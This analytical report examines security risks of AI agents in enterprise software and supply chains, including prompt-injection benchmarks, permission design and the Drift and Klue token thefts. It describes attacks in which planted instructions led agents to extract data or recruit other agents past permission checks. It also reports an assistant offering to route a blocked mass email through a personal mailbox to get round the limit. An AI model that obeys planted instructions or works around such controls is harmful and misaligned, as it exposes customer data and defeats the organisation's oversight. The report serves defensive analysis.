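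Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. The researchers said the attack could have extracted anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical setup includes accounts and contacts. If a utility or hospital keeps customer or patient contacts in Salesforce, stealing them this way would be a data breach but would not interrupt service.

Both of Salesforce's fixes addressed how data could leave the system. Blocking malicious text from entering is harder, because Web-to-Lead is meant to let strangers put text into the CRM. If an agent's job is to read that text, each new way of sending data out that researchers find can make the same attack possible again.

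Other 2026 findings suggest the pattern extends beyond one vendor. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security found flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that could let attackers extract data through public forms, and both companies issued patches. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack on Rovo, the agent in Atlassian's Jira and Confluence products, that extracted tickets and internal documents despite an organisation-wide restriction on web searches. This case is the closest to the water utility's because Jira is a ticketing product.

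Agents that organisations use for defence have the same weakness. The AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* showed that attackers can turn Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents against users who ask them to check untrusted code.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use against agents. At least one group has already used prompt injection in an operation, planting text about a nuclear weapon in malware to disrupt AI analysis, according to *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026). The planted text was meant to hide an attack from defenders, not to hijack a victim's agent to steal data or alter records.

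### How often attacks succeed

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, is a broad comparison of current models. The company took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and planted instructions in them based on attacks its researchers had discovered. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. An attack counts as a success if the agent does something harmful for the attacker, such as sending out data or running ransomware.

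Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models, but the rate varied widely by model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, attacks succeeded in 91.4% of cases. The choice of model provider therefore makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed, and the software vendor usually makes that choice.

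Small differences between the top models mean little. The published percentages fit a total of 210 test cases per model, so Gemini 4 Carbon probably failed in five and Gemini 4 Argon in nine, and their margins of error overlap. Newer models are not always safer. Grok 4.7 did much better than Grok 4.5, which failed in 33.3% of cases, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in 50.0%, compared with 31.4% for the earlier Kimi K3.

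These rates don't measure the chance that a random malicious email will succeed against a random utility, because PromptArmor set out to build attacks that work on the best models, and it advertises its high success rates. It also scored models, whereas Copilot and Agentforce surround their models with filters and permission checks. But a determined attacker can tailor the text to one product and keep trying. The leaderboard is labeled "k=5", but it is unclear whether a score counts single attempts or the best of five, so the scores can't be used to calculate how much repeated attempts help.

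Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report released with the model in February 2026, reports attack results by setting and number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has since released newer models, but these results still show that a vendor can truthfully report a 0% attack success rate for a model that would fail often in a different product.

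Results from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Gray Swan, a security firm, found that a single "very strong" attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Over 100 attempts, the rate rose to 63%, compared with as much as 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. These figures and those in *FrontierBreach* don't establish a trend, because the attacks and tasks were different.

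Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 with published code, data or attack texts, along with 11 benchmarks. They found inconsistent measures of success and few tests in which attackers adapted to a defence. Chu adds that no benchmark in the 2026 survey covered attacks that persist from one session to the next, so a buyer cannot use a low score to judge the risk from instructions that end up in an agent's memory.

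### What repetition does to a low success rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a 1% success rate per attempt understates the risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, each with success rate *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

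If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Sending another email costs almost nothing. This is why Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", and why he prefers removing one part of the trifecta to relying on a filter that catches nearly every attack.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. Measured results show that they are not.

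| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% after 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% after 200 |

(The 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the figure in the 1% example only by coincidence.) Repetition helped the attackers a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because an average rate combines easy and hard cases. Suppose that five out of 100 planted instructions always work on an agent and the other 95 never do. The average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who sends one of the 95 a thousand times will fail every time.

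Real attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. They can change the wording after each failure, so that the tenth attempt has a better chance than the first. A criminal who can get a trial account for the same product may also be able to refine the text there and send the victim only the version that works, so the victim would see one attempt with a high chance of success.

Defenders also get chances to react. David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine their text, so failed tool calls in an operator's logs could reveal an attack early. A vendor that spots the attempts can then change its product before one succeeds. This works only if the vendor records those calls and somebody looks at them, and it would not catch an attacker who had practised elsewhere.

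Attempts against different organisations are also not independent. If 100 utilities use the same ticketing agent with similar settings, an email that works against the agent at one will probably work at many of the others, so sending it to all 100 is closer to one attempt with 100 possible victims than to 100 separate attempts.

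## How do permissions and credentials widen the damage?

An agent can do only what its permissions allow, so the same planted text may cause a nuisance at one utility and a serious breach at another. Most of the mistakes that widen the damage predate AI, but agents make them more harmful because an attacker who controls an agent can give it a goal and let it work out the steps.

### Borrowed permissions and an agent's own account

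An agent either acts with the permissions of the person using it, which engineers call delegated authority, or has its own account, with permissions that stay the same whoever uses the agent.

Large vendors let agents run either with the permissions of the person using them or under a separate account. ServiceNow sells software that organisations use for support tickets and other internal requests. By default, its agents run as a "dynamic user", taking on the roles of whoever started them, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. A customer can instead create an "AI user", an account with fixed roles. At Salesforce, the choice depends on the type of agent. An agent that helps employees works under the login of the person it is helping, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*. For a customer-service agent, the administrator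 picks an "Agent User" from a list, according to Salesforce's *Step-by-step Guide Agentforce*.

An agent that borrows its user's permissions can't open a payroll file for a clerk who lacks access to it. Borrowing typically fails when the agent gets far more access than the task needs. A senior engineer who asks for a summary of one ticket may give the agent the power to edit thousands. If that ticket contains a prompt injection, the planted instructions run with the engineer's permissions. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* acknowledges that inheriting all of a user's roles can lead to excessive access.

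According to a post by Victor Chen on ServiceNow's website, customers can restrict an agent to a list of approved roles when it borrows a user's permissions, and newer releases require them to do so. The restriction does not apply to agents with their own accounts.

Borrowed permissions can also combine in ways nobody planned. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) describes a case with no attacker, in which an employee asked an AI assistant to start a mass email. The company's system blocked it for exceeding the recipient limit. The assistant was also connected to the employee's personal mailbox, so it offered to send the messages from there, and the employee agreed without realising what that meant.

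An agent with its own account is more likely to become a confused deputy. It can often do things its users can't, which is usually why the organisation gave it an account. ServiceNow explains that a job needing higher privileges would fail if the agent borrowed the user's identity, but with an AI user it will "succeed even when invoked by a user with lower privileges". A utility might use such an agent to let clerks confirm that a payment arrived without showing them the customer's bank details. A clerk who words the request differently may get the agent to reveal those details, unless the software around the agent checks what the clerk is allowed to see.

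Administrators can easily mistake a limit on who may start an agent for a limit on what the agent can do. In ServiceNow's product, an access control list sets only the first kind of limit. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* calls this "a common source of confusion". If an administrator allows only 50 trained employees to start an agent, the agent can still do everything it could before, and a stranger could still influence it by sending an email that it reads.

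### One service agent under four settings

The login an agent uses can greatly affect how much damage it can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water utility has 240,000 customer accounts, divided equally among 12 districts, and an agent that answers questions about those accounts and updates them. A service representative can open only the 20,000 accounts in one district, and can only correct contact details, book visits and waive late fees. The utility also has an organisation-wide login for the agent, which can make those changes in every district and can also issue refunds, replace the bank details for automatic payments and close accounts.

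| Agent runs as | Customer records it can read | Kinds of change it can make | Records × kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative in one district | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |
| The organisation-wide account | 240,000 | 6 | 1,440,000 |
| An administrator who asks the same question | 240,000 | 6, plus staff accounts and permissions | 1,440,000, plus control of staff accounts |
| Its own account, limited to customers with open tickets | 400 | 2 (book a visit, waive a late fee) | 800 |

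An attacker who takes over the agent can read 12 times as many records through the organisation-wide account as through the representative's permissions, and can make 24 times as many different changes. The kinds of change matter more than the number. Waiving every late fee in a district would cost the utility some money, but replacing bank details could send customers' refunds to a criminal.

The last two rows show that neither way of granting authority is inherently safer. An agent that borrows its user's permissions is dangerous when an administrator uses it, and an agent with its own account can be the safest of the four if that account has limited access.

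Wider permissions do not make the agent faster. If the software allows one change every two seconds, the agent can make 1,800 changes an hour under any of these settings. At that rate, altering every record would take about 11 hours in one district and more than five days across all 12. An attacker with a single night would therefore alter roughly the same number of records either way, but could choose the most valuable ones with the organisation-wide account.

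An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm if nothing limits how often it uses them. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which planted instructions cause ticketing agents to split every ticket into smaller ones. Ticket volume rises 100-fold and the system stops working, even though the agents only edited tickets.

### How permissions outgrow the job

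Organisations often give agents too much access at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains part of the reason. A long-lived key with broad access is often the quickest way to get a trial agent working, and the trial may then become the real system with the same key.

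Permissions also accumulate. A utility might let its maintenance agent order parts directly during a storm and never withdraw the permission. Employees collect unneeded access in the same way, but many never use it or even know they have it. Unused access is a greater risk with an agent because the agent may try several routes to a goal. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that it could use unexpected tools or pick up forgotten credentials.

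Recorded Future, which sells information about cyber threats, predicted in March 2026 that the first data breach carried out through agents would "very likely" involve default permission settings. This prediction is an analyst's judgement and doesn't measure how common such settings are.

Some software checks an agent's permissions when the agent starts, then keeps using the stored result even if the permissions change. Suppose a utility's agent starts at 8 a.m. with access to billing, and an administrator withdraws that access at 10. At noon the agent may still be changing bills because the software is relying on the 8 a.m. check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a stale "allow" decision. In their support-ticket scenario, stored decisions let a compromised scheduling component use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

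Credentials can last too long. Many API keys and OAuth tokens are bearer credentials, which anyone with a copy can use. A token that expires after an hour is of little use to a thief the next day, but one with no expiry date works until somebody revokes it, and nobody is likely to do that before noticing the theft. Fisher and Galluzzo add that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If several agents share a key, a thief who copies it gets the access of all of them, and the operator can't revoke it without interrupting them all.

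### Agents that accept one another's output

Agents can pass work to other agents, and the receiving agent often treats the request as legitimate because of where it came from. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that if agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can also affect A.

Aaron Costello, then head of research at the SaaS security company AppOmni, showed that a low-privileged user of ServiceNow's product could get restricted data through an agent run by an administrator. He created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions for the agent in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The instructions told the agent to find other agents if it couldn't do everything itself. The agent found one that could read and edit records, and this second agent copied the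 contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Both agents passed every permission check because they were using the administrator's permissions. Costello found that ServiceNow placed agents in the same team by default when customers deployed them to the same chat channel, and made them discoverable to one another. In other tests, he got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address.

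ServiceNow told Costello that the product was working as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The company has a point, since customers could separate the agents or require a person to approve each action, and Costello says the attack works only when the agents' tools run without approval. But he also says many administrators did not realise that their agents were grouped. ServiceNow later introduced compulsory role limits, which should also reduce what an attacker can do through an administrator's identity.

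There is little systematic evidence on how often such attacks work. Most tests in the studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely involved a single agent, and complex groups of agents received less attention. Costello showed that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that it would succeed in most organisations.

### The procurement scenario

The joint guidance from May 2026 combines several of these weaknesses in a hypothetical scenario about purchasing.

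An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and stored contracts, and it reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it.

An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation considers low-risk. The guidance does not name the tool, but it could be as ordinary as a currency converter. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without the finance director's password by passing carefully worded requests to the agent, which has the authority to do both. In the audit records, a trusted agent appears to be doing its usual work, which delays discovery.

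The organisation mistakenly rated the tool's risk by what the tool itself could access. A currency converter that can read only exchange rates can still cause harm, because its output goes to an agent that can spend money. A realistic risk rating would account for the most powerful agent that uses the tool.

The scenario leaves out some ordinary protections. Many finance departments require a second person to approve a large payment, and a supplier may question a changed contract. The attack becomes much more plausible if the organisation has removed those steps for speed, or if the second approver is another agent that relies on the first. The guidance does not estimate how likely the attack is.

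### An identity error at ServiceNow

CVE-2025-12420, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, is a real case in which an agent made an ordinary identity error much worse. According to ServiceNow's description in the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

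Costello also discovered two faults in a channel that ServiceNow had opened to let outside programs, including other companies' agents, communicate with its own agents. AppOmni published his longer account. Every customer's system shipped with the same fixed secret for authenticating those outside programs. If a program presented that secret and an employee's email address, ServiceNow's software treated it as that employee, without requiring a password or a second login step.

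Neither fault involves a language model. Costello considered the risk from the two faults alone "relatively minimal". An impostor could have messaged support staff in an employee's name, but could not have seen the staff's reply.

The channel was dangerous because it gave access to ServiceNow's agents, which would work with the impersonated person's permissions. One of them, an example agent that ServiceNow supplied with the product, could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and roles. Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new administrator account, which gave him full access to the test system.

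The agent asked for human approval before it created the account, but the software accepted the impostor's approval as the administrator's. Costello found that an agent could run through this route as long as it was active in the system, even if the customer had never connected it to a chat channel. An organisation could therefore have been exposed through an agent that none of its employees used.

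AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent, while customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. The flaw became public in January 2026. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, whose title uses AppOmni's nickname for the flaw, also describes it as a serious weakness rather than a breach.

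AppOmni called the ServiceNow flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to that time. The company sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so the ranking deserves some scepticism, but the comparison with and without the agent is persuasive, because the same two faults that allowed a misleading message without the agent allowed a takeover of the whole platform with it. The faulty channel had also arrived with ServiceNow's AI agents application, so the agent product introduced both the identity error and the means of exploiting it. ServiceNow classified the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

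### Why investigators may see nothing wrong

In all of these cases, the software would record an authorised account doing something it was allowed to do. If the agent borrows an employee's permissions, the log may show only the employee's name, with no sign of the agent. If the agent has its own account, the log may not show which person or document prompted the action. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who authorised a transaction, which is particularly important for banks and hospitals.

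Security software often looks for unusual behaviour, such as a clerk opening thousands of files at 3 a.m., but an agent may do that every night as part of its job. Approval records can also be misleading. People who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, so a log can list an action as approved by someone who had no idea what it was.

The records may also be incomplete or hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents produce very large, repetitive logs, from which it is hard to extract the useful parts. When several agents share a task, each agent's log may cover only part of what happened, and some of their tools may run outside the organisation's monitoring. Investigators can't always reconstruct an event by repeating the request, since an agent may act differently the second time even when the request looks identical.

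Agents inside a vendor's platform are even harder to observe. Many organisations inspect AI traffic at a gateway between their own systems and the model provider. The Hacker News points out that an agent running inside Salesforce, Slack or Microsoft 365 can read records and write replies there without sending anything through the customer's gateway.

Vendors can make their agents' activity easier to trace. Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes a way to distinguish agents' sessions from people's on the company's cloud data platform, and to record both the type of agent and the user it was acting for. U.S. guidance is at an early stage. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, is still collecting comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

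At the water utility, an investigator would have the doctored PDF and the false work order, but probably could not prove that the PDF led to the work order without the vendor's records of the agent's run, if the vendor had kept any.

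## How does a breach at one software vendor reach many customers?

A software vendor often holds credentials that give access to its customers' accounts with other companies, so an attacker who steals them from one vendor can get into hundreds of those accounts. Attackers did this to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, in August 2025, and to Klue, which sells intelligence about competitors, in June 2026. In both cases they copied data that customers kept in Salesforce, without having to trick an AI model or log in with any customer's password.

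### How one theft yields hundreds of tokens

The route starts when a customer consents to a connection, as the water utility administrator did by clicking "allow". Suppose the ticketing vendor wrote the connector to the asset database and therefore received the resulting OAuth token.

The vendor then stores the token so that its software can keep working when the administrator isn't there to log in. It usually stores both an access token, which opens the database for a limited time, and a refresh token, which the software uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. If 500 utilities have connected their databases, the vendor holds 500 pairs of tokens, often in one system.

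An attacker who gets into that system can copy them all. The utilities' firewalls, passwords and staff training can't prevent this, because the attacker hasn't reached the utilities' own systems yet.

Finally, the attacker presents the tokens to the 500 databases. If the tokens are bearer credentials, the databases accept them from anyone. Multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to an employee's phone, doesn't stop the attacker, because the administrator completed that step when approving the connection. The requests also come through the usual interface under the vendor's account. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) notes that this made the Salesforce thefts look like normal activity.

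Attackers can also reach many customers by tampering with a model, code package or connector the customers share, but token theft requires no change to anything they run.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Many of these companies connected it to their Salesforce records, which often included support requests.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code, from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker later entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. How the attacker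 first got into the GitHub account remains unexplained. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from the body that oversees U.S. brokerage firms, suggested that the tokens came from phishing. Mandiant's finding is better evidence because its investigators examined Drift's systems.

The thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large volumes of records and then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data platform. Google judged that the attacker's main aim was to collect such credentials. One of the attacker's programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests it was designed to go through many organisations in turn. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's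 core platform.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies, published the most detailed account from a victim. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records, studying how support staff handled cases and looking up the limits on data requests. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

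Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into those support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens belonging to customers, some of whom may never have heard of Drift. It replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of them. The attacker did not get into Cloudflare's services.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token for the Drift application. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August. Salesloft had also told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised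 customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. A customer who trusted the original notice could have left other tokens active for eight more days.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. FINRA later repeated the figure without "potentially". TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports about 760 Salesforce accounts and 1.5 billion records. The number of records is a poor measure of harm, because a record can contain a job title or a working password.

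In October, a hacking group called ShinyHunters threatened to publish the stolen data. Salesforce told customers it would not pay, according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025).

### What the Drift breach says about agents

AI had little to do with how the breach worked, although FINRA called it an "AI supply chain attack". The attacker did not plant instructions for Drift's model or prompt its chatbot. Tokens for an ordinary calendar application with the same permissions would have given the attacker access to the same records. Clari/Salesloft said the incident did not affect its other AI agents, which research sales prospects and personalise emails.

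The breach is therefore much better evidence that shared vendors spread harm than that agents add new routes of attack, a separate claim that it supports only weakly.

The Drift breach is relevant to agents because an agent that works across several products needs access to each of them. After adding an agent, a vendor that once connected only to a customer's contact list may also hold tokens for the customer's email, files and asset database. Those tokens may allow it to change data as well as read it. The Drift attacker copied data, but someone who stole an agent's token for creating work orders could create false ones without having to trick the model with a doctored PDF. It is unknown how many such tokens vendors have added because of agents.

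### Klue, June 2026

Klue's main product gives salespeople short briefings on competitors, and customers connect it to Salesforce and other systems that hold sales data. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on 11 June an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that handles those connections. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

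One of the victims, the security company Huntress (2026), wrote that the attacker had apparently started with a credential that Klue created for a trial integration, later abandoned, and never disabled. This mistake, which exposed other companies' data, is the same as leaving an AI agent's key active after a trial.

| | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Klue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI chat for company websites | Briefings on competitors |
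| Way in | Salesloft's GitHub account | An old GitHub token that still worked |
| How the attacker got customers' tokens | Took them from Drift's cloud environment | Added code that collected them |
| Time from the start of the theft to revocation | 12 days | About a day |
| Organisations | More than 700 potentially affected | About two dozen confirmed |
| Apparent aim | Finding passwords and keys; extortion followed | Extortion |

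The count of two dozen comes from SecurityWeek, which adds that Klue has hundreds of customers and that the true number could be higher. On 24 June, someone claiming to have the stolen data said they would name nearly 200 companies, but Huntress had not verified the claim.

Security companies were prominent among the victims. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) lists Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) on Klue adds several more, including BeyondTrust and HackerOne. Tanium, BeyondTrust and HackerOne had also lost Salesforce data through Drift ten months earlier. A water utility is unlikely to prevent such losses by choosing its vendors more carefully, since even these three security companies lost data this way twice in a year.

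The stolen data was less sensitive than the support cases in the Drift breach. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes, subscription details and salespeople's notes, but found no sign that the attacker had taken passwords, payment card data or data from its security products. The attacker seems to have exported everything within reach. One file with the payment company Stripe's name in its title contained little more than dates. John Snyder, whose IT company uses Huntress, said the attackers seemed to have taken "a whole bunch of normal CRM data" (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*).

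Even ordinary sales data can help a criminal write a convincing email, because it shows which products a customer uses, what it pays and whom it deals with. Jamf warned its customers to expect people posing as its staff.

Klue alerted customers on 13 June without identifying which of them had lost data. Three days later, the attacker emailed some Huntress employees and gave the company 48 hours to respond. SC Media attributes the Klue thefts to ShinyHunters, the group linked to Drift. Huntress makes a stronger case that a newer group, Icarus, was responsible, because the contact details in the emails matched those on Icarus's website.

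### Infrastructure operators and their suppliers

Few of the known victims run critical infrastructure, but several supply it. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a public list of company statements, names 31 organisations. The list includes Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver web traffic, and Megaport, which sells network connections. It also includes Workday, whose personnel software large employers use, and security suppliers such as Palo Alto Networks and Tenable. These companies generally reported losing contact details or support-case text, and none reported damage to its services.

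After the Drift breach, FINRA said it knew of several affected vendors that brokerage firms use, but it did not name them. Victims of the Klue breach included Insurity, which supplies the insurance industry, and AlertMedia, which sells software for sending emergency alerts.

The 31 names on the Drift list include no water utility, power company or hospital. That is weak evidence that they escaped, since the list covers less than 5% of the organisations Google counted. But Drift and Klue are tools for companies with large sales teams, which most water utilities don't have. A similar theft from a vendor of maintenance or patient-records software would affect more utilities and hospitals.

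### A vendor's own vendors

An operator can also lose data through a company it has never dealt with. National Grid, an electricity and gas utility, hired CLEAResult to help run its energy-efficiency programmes. CLEAResult used MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software. Criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit and exposed National Grid customers' names, contact details, account numbers and energy use, according to HEAL Security's *National Grid customer data exposed in ‘cyber incident,’ utility says*. National Grid did not run MOVEit, so it could not have patched the flaw. It was in the same position as a customer of a Drift customer, although the Drift attackers used stolen tokens rather than a software flaw.

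Tokens stolen in one breach may have led to another. In November 2025, Salesforce disclosed suspicious activity through applications from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships and had itself been a victim of the Drift thefts. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts.

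The evidence linking the two breaches comes partly from the hackers themselves. TechRadar reported that a member of ShinyHunters said the group had entered Gainsight using secrets stolen through Drift. The claim is plausible, since the Drift attacker was searching for such secrets. The victims' identities are less certain. SiliconANGLE wrote that the telecommunications company Verizon was believed to be among them, but TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reported that none of the companies the hackers claimed as victims had confirmed a breach.

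Operators have trouble even listing their indirect suppliers. Infrastructure operators often rely on dozens of suppliers, including their suppliers' suppliers, according to *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a review focused on Australia. In its Klue alert, FINRA asked brokerages to find out whether any of their critical vendors used Klue. A brokerage can usually learn this only by asking each vendor.

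A vendor's suppliers can also change quickly. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new subprocessors, which are companies that handle customers' data on a vendor's behalf, including one that sells a chatbot. Some indirect suppliers handle logins, as WorkOS does for other software makers. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes unauthorised access to one of the company's internal tools.

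### Many small risks and one shared risk

Two calculations with invented numbers show how vendors' risks add up, first for one operator and then for a whole sector.

Suppose a utility uses 40 software vendors, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The utility could lower this to about 18% by halving the number of vendors or by using 40 vendors that are each half as risky. This calculation leaves out the severity of a compromise, which depends on which systems each vendor's access tokens can reach.

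Suppose 100 utilities each face a 1% chance of a breach each year. If they use separate systems with independent risks, the expected number of breaches is 100 × 0.01, or one a year. If they all depend on one vendor, and a compromise there reaches every customer, there is a 1% chance of 100 breaches, which also averages one a year. If every breach costs the same amount, the expected losses are equal too.

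| | Separate systems | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more breaches in the same year | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

If each of 100 utilities independently has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance that ten or more are breached is about 0.000000076, or less than one in ten million. This comes from the binomial distribution, by summing the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of 100 times 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for each *k* from 10 to 100. With the shared vendor, the chance is roughly 130,000 times as high.

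A sector with a shared vendor would therefore look safer in most years. It might go decades without a breach before one reached all 100 utilities. If the utilities had separate systems, at least one would be breached in about two years out of three, and the others could learn from it.

Whether that is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of utilities breached. If each utility loses only a contact list, 100 losses may be about 100 times as bad as one. If the utilities need outside help to recover, they will compete for the same few incident-response companies, and neighbours that would normally lend staff will need help themselves. The harm could then be much more than 100 times as great, so two scenarios with the same expected number of breaches could differ in expected harm.

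Actual breaches fall between the two cases. Only some of Klue's customers have confirmed losses. In the Drift breach, according to The Record, someone tried and failed to use a stolen token to access the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity-management company. A vendor's customers can differ in their settings and in what they connect, so one compromise does not necessarily reach all of them.

### The case for relying on large vendors

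The comparison above assumed that a shared vendor is as likely to suffer a breach as a small utility that runs its own software. A large vendor may be much less likely to suffer one, because it can pay for security staff who work around the clock. A utility with two IT employees would probably not notice unusual database requests at 3 a.m. Dong and colleagues also report that infrastructure operators' security teams are often too busy with day-to-day incidents to do sustained work on their supply chains.

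The Klue breach supports this argument. Klue says Salesforce warned it of suspicious activity the day after the attacker added the code, and Klue disabled the affected service that morning. Poireault credits ReliaQuest with spotting the activity first. Either way, a company that could see its own systems alerted a vendor that could then protect all its customers. Salesforce also disabled the Klue application for everyone on 17 June, according to its *Security Advisory*.

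Central control also helped in the Drift breach, though later. Salesloft could invalidate all the OAuth tokens it managed. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with their own API keys had to revoke each key in those products, and some may not have known they needed to.

The same control can interrupt customers' work. During the Drift investigation, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although investigators had found no malicious activity in it. Customers could still use the product, but for days it could not exchange records with Salesforce. A utility whose maintenance agent depended on such a connection would have had to enter work orders by hand.

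Better security at the shared vendor lowers the average loss, but a joint failure can remain far more likely than with separate systems. If the vendor in the example cuts its yearly risk of a breach from 1% to 0.25%, expected breaches among the utilities fall from one a year to one every four years. The chance that ten or more utilities have a breach together is then 0.25%, still about 33,000 times the chance with separate systems. A large vendor is also a more valuable target, so attackers may put more effort into it than into any one utility.

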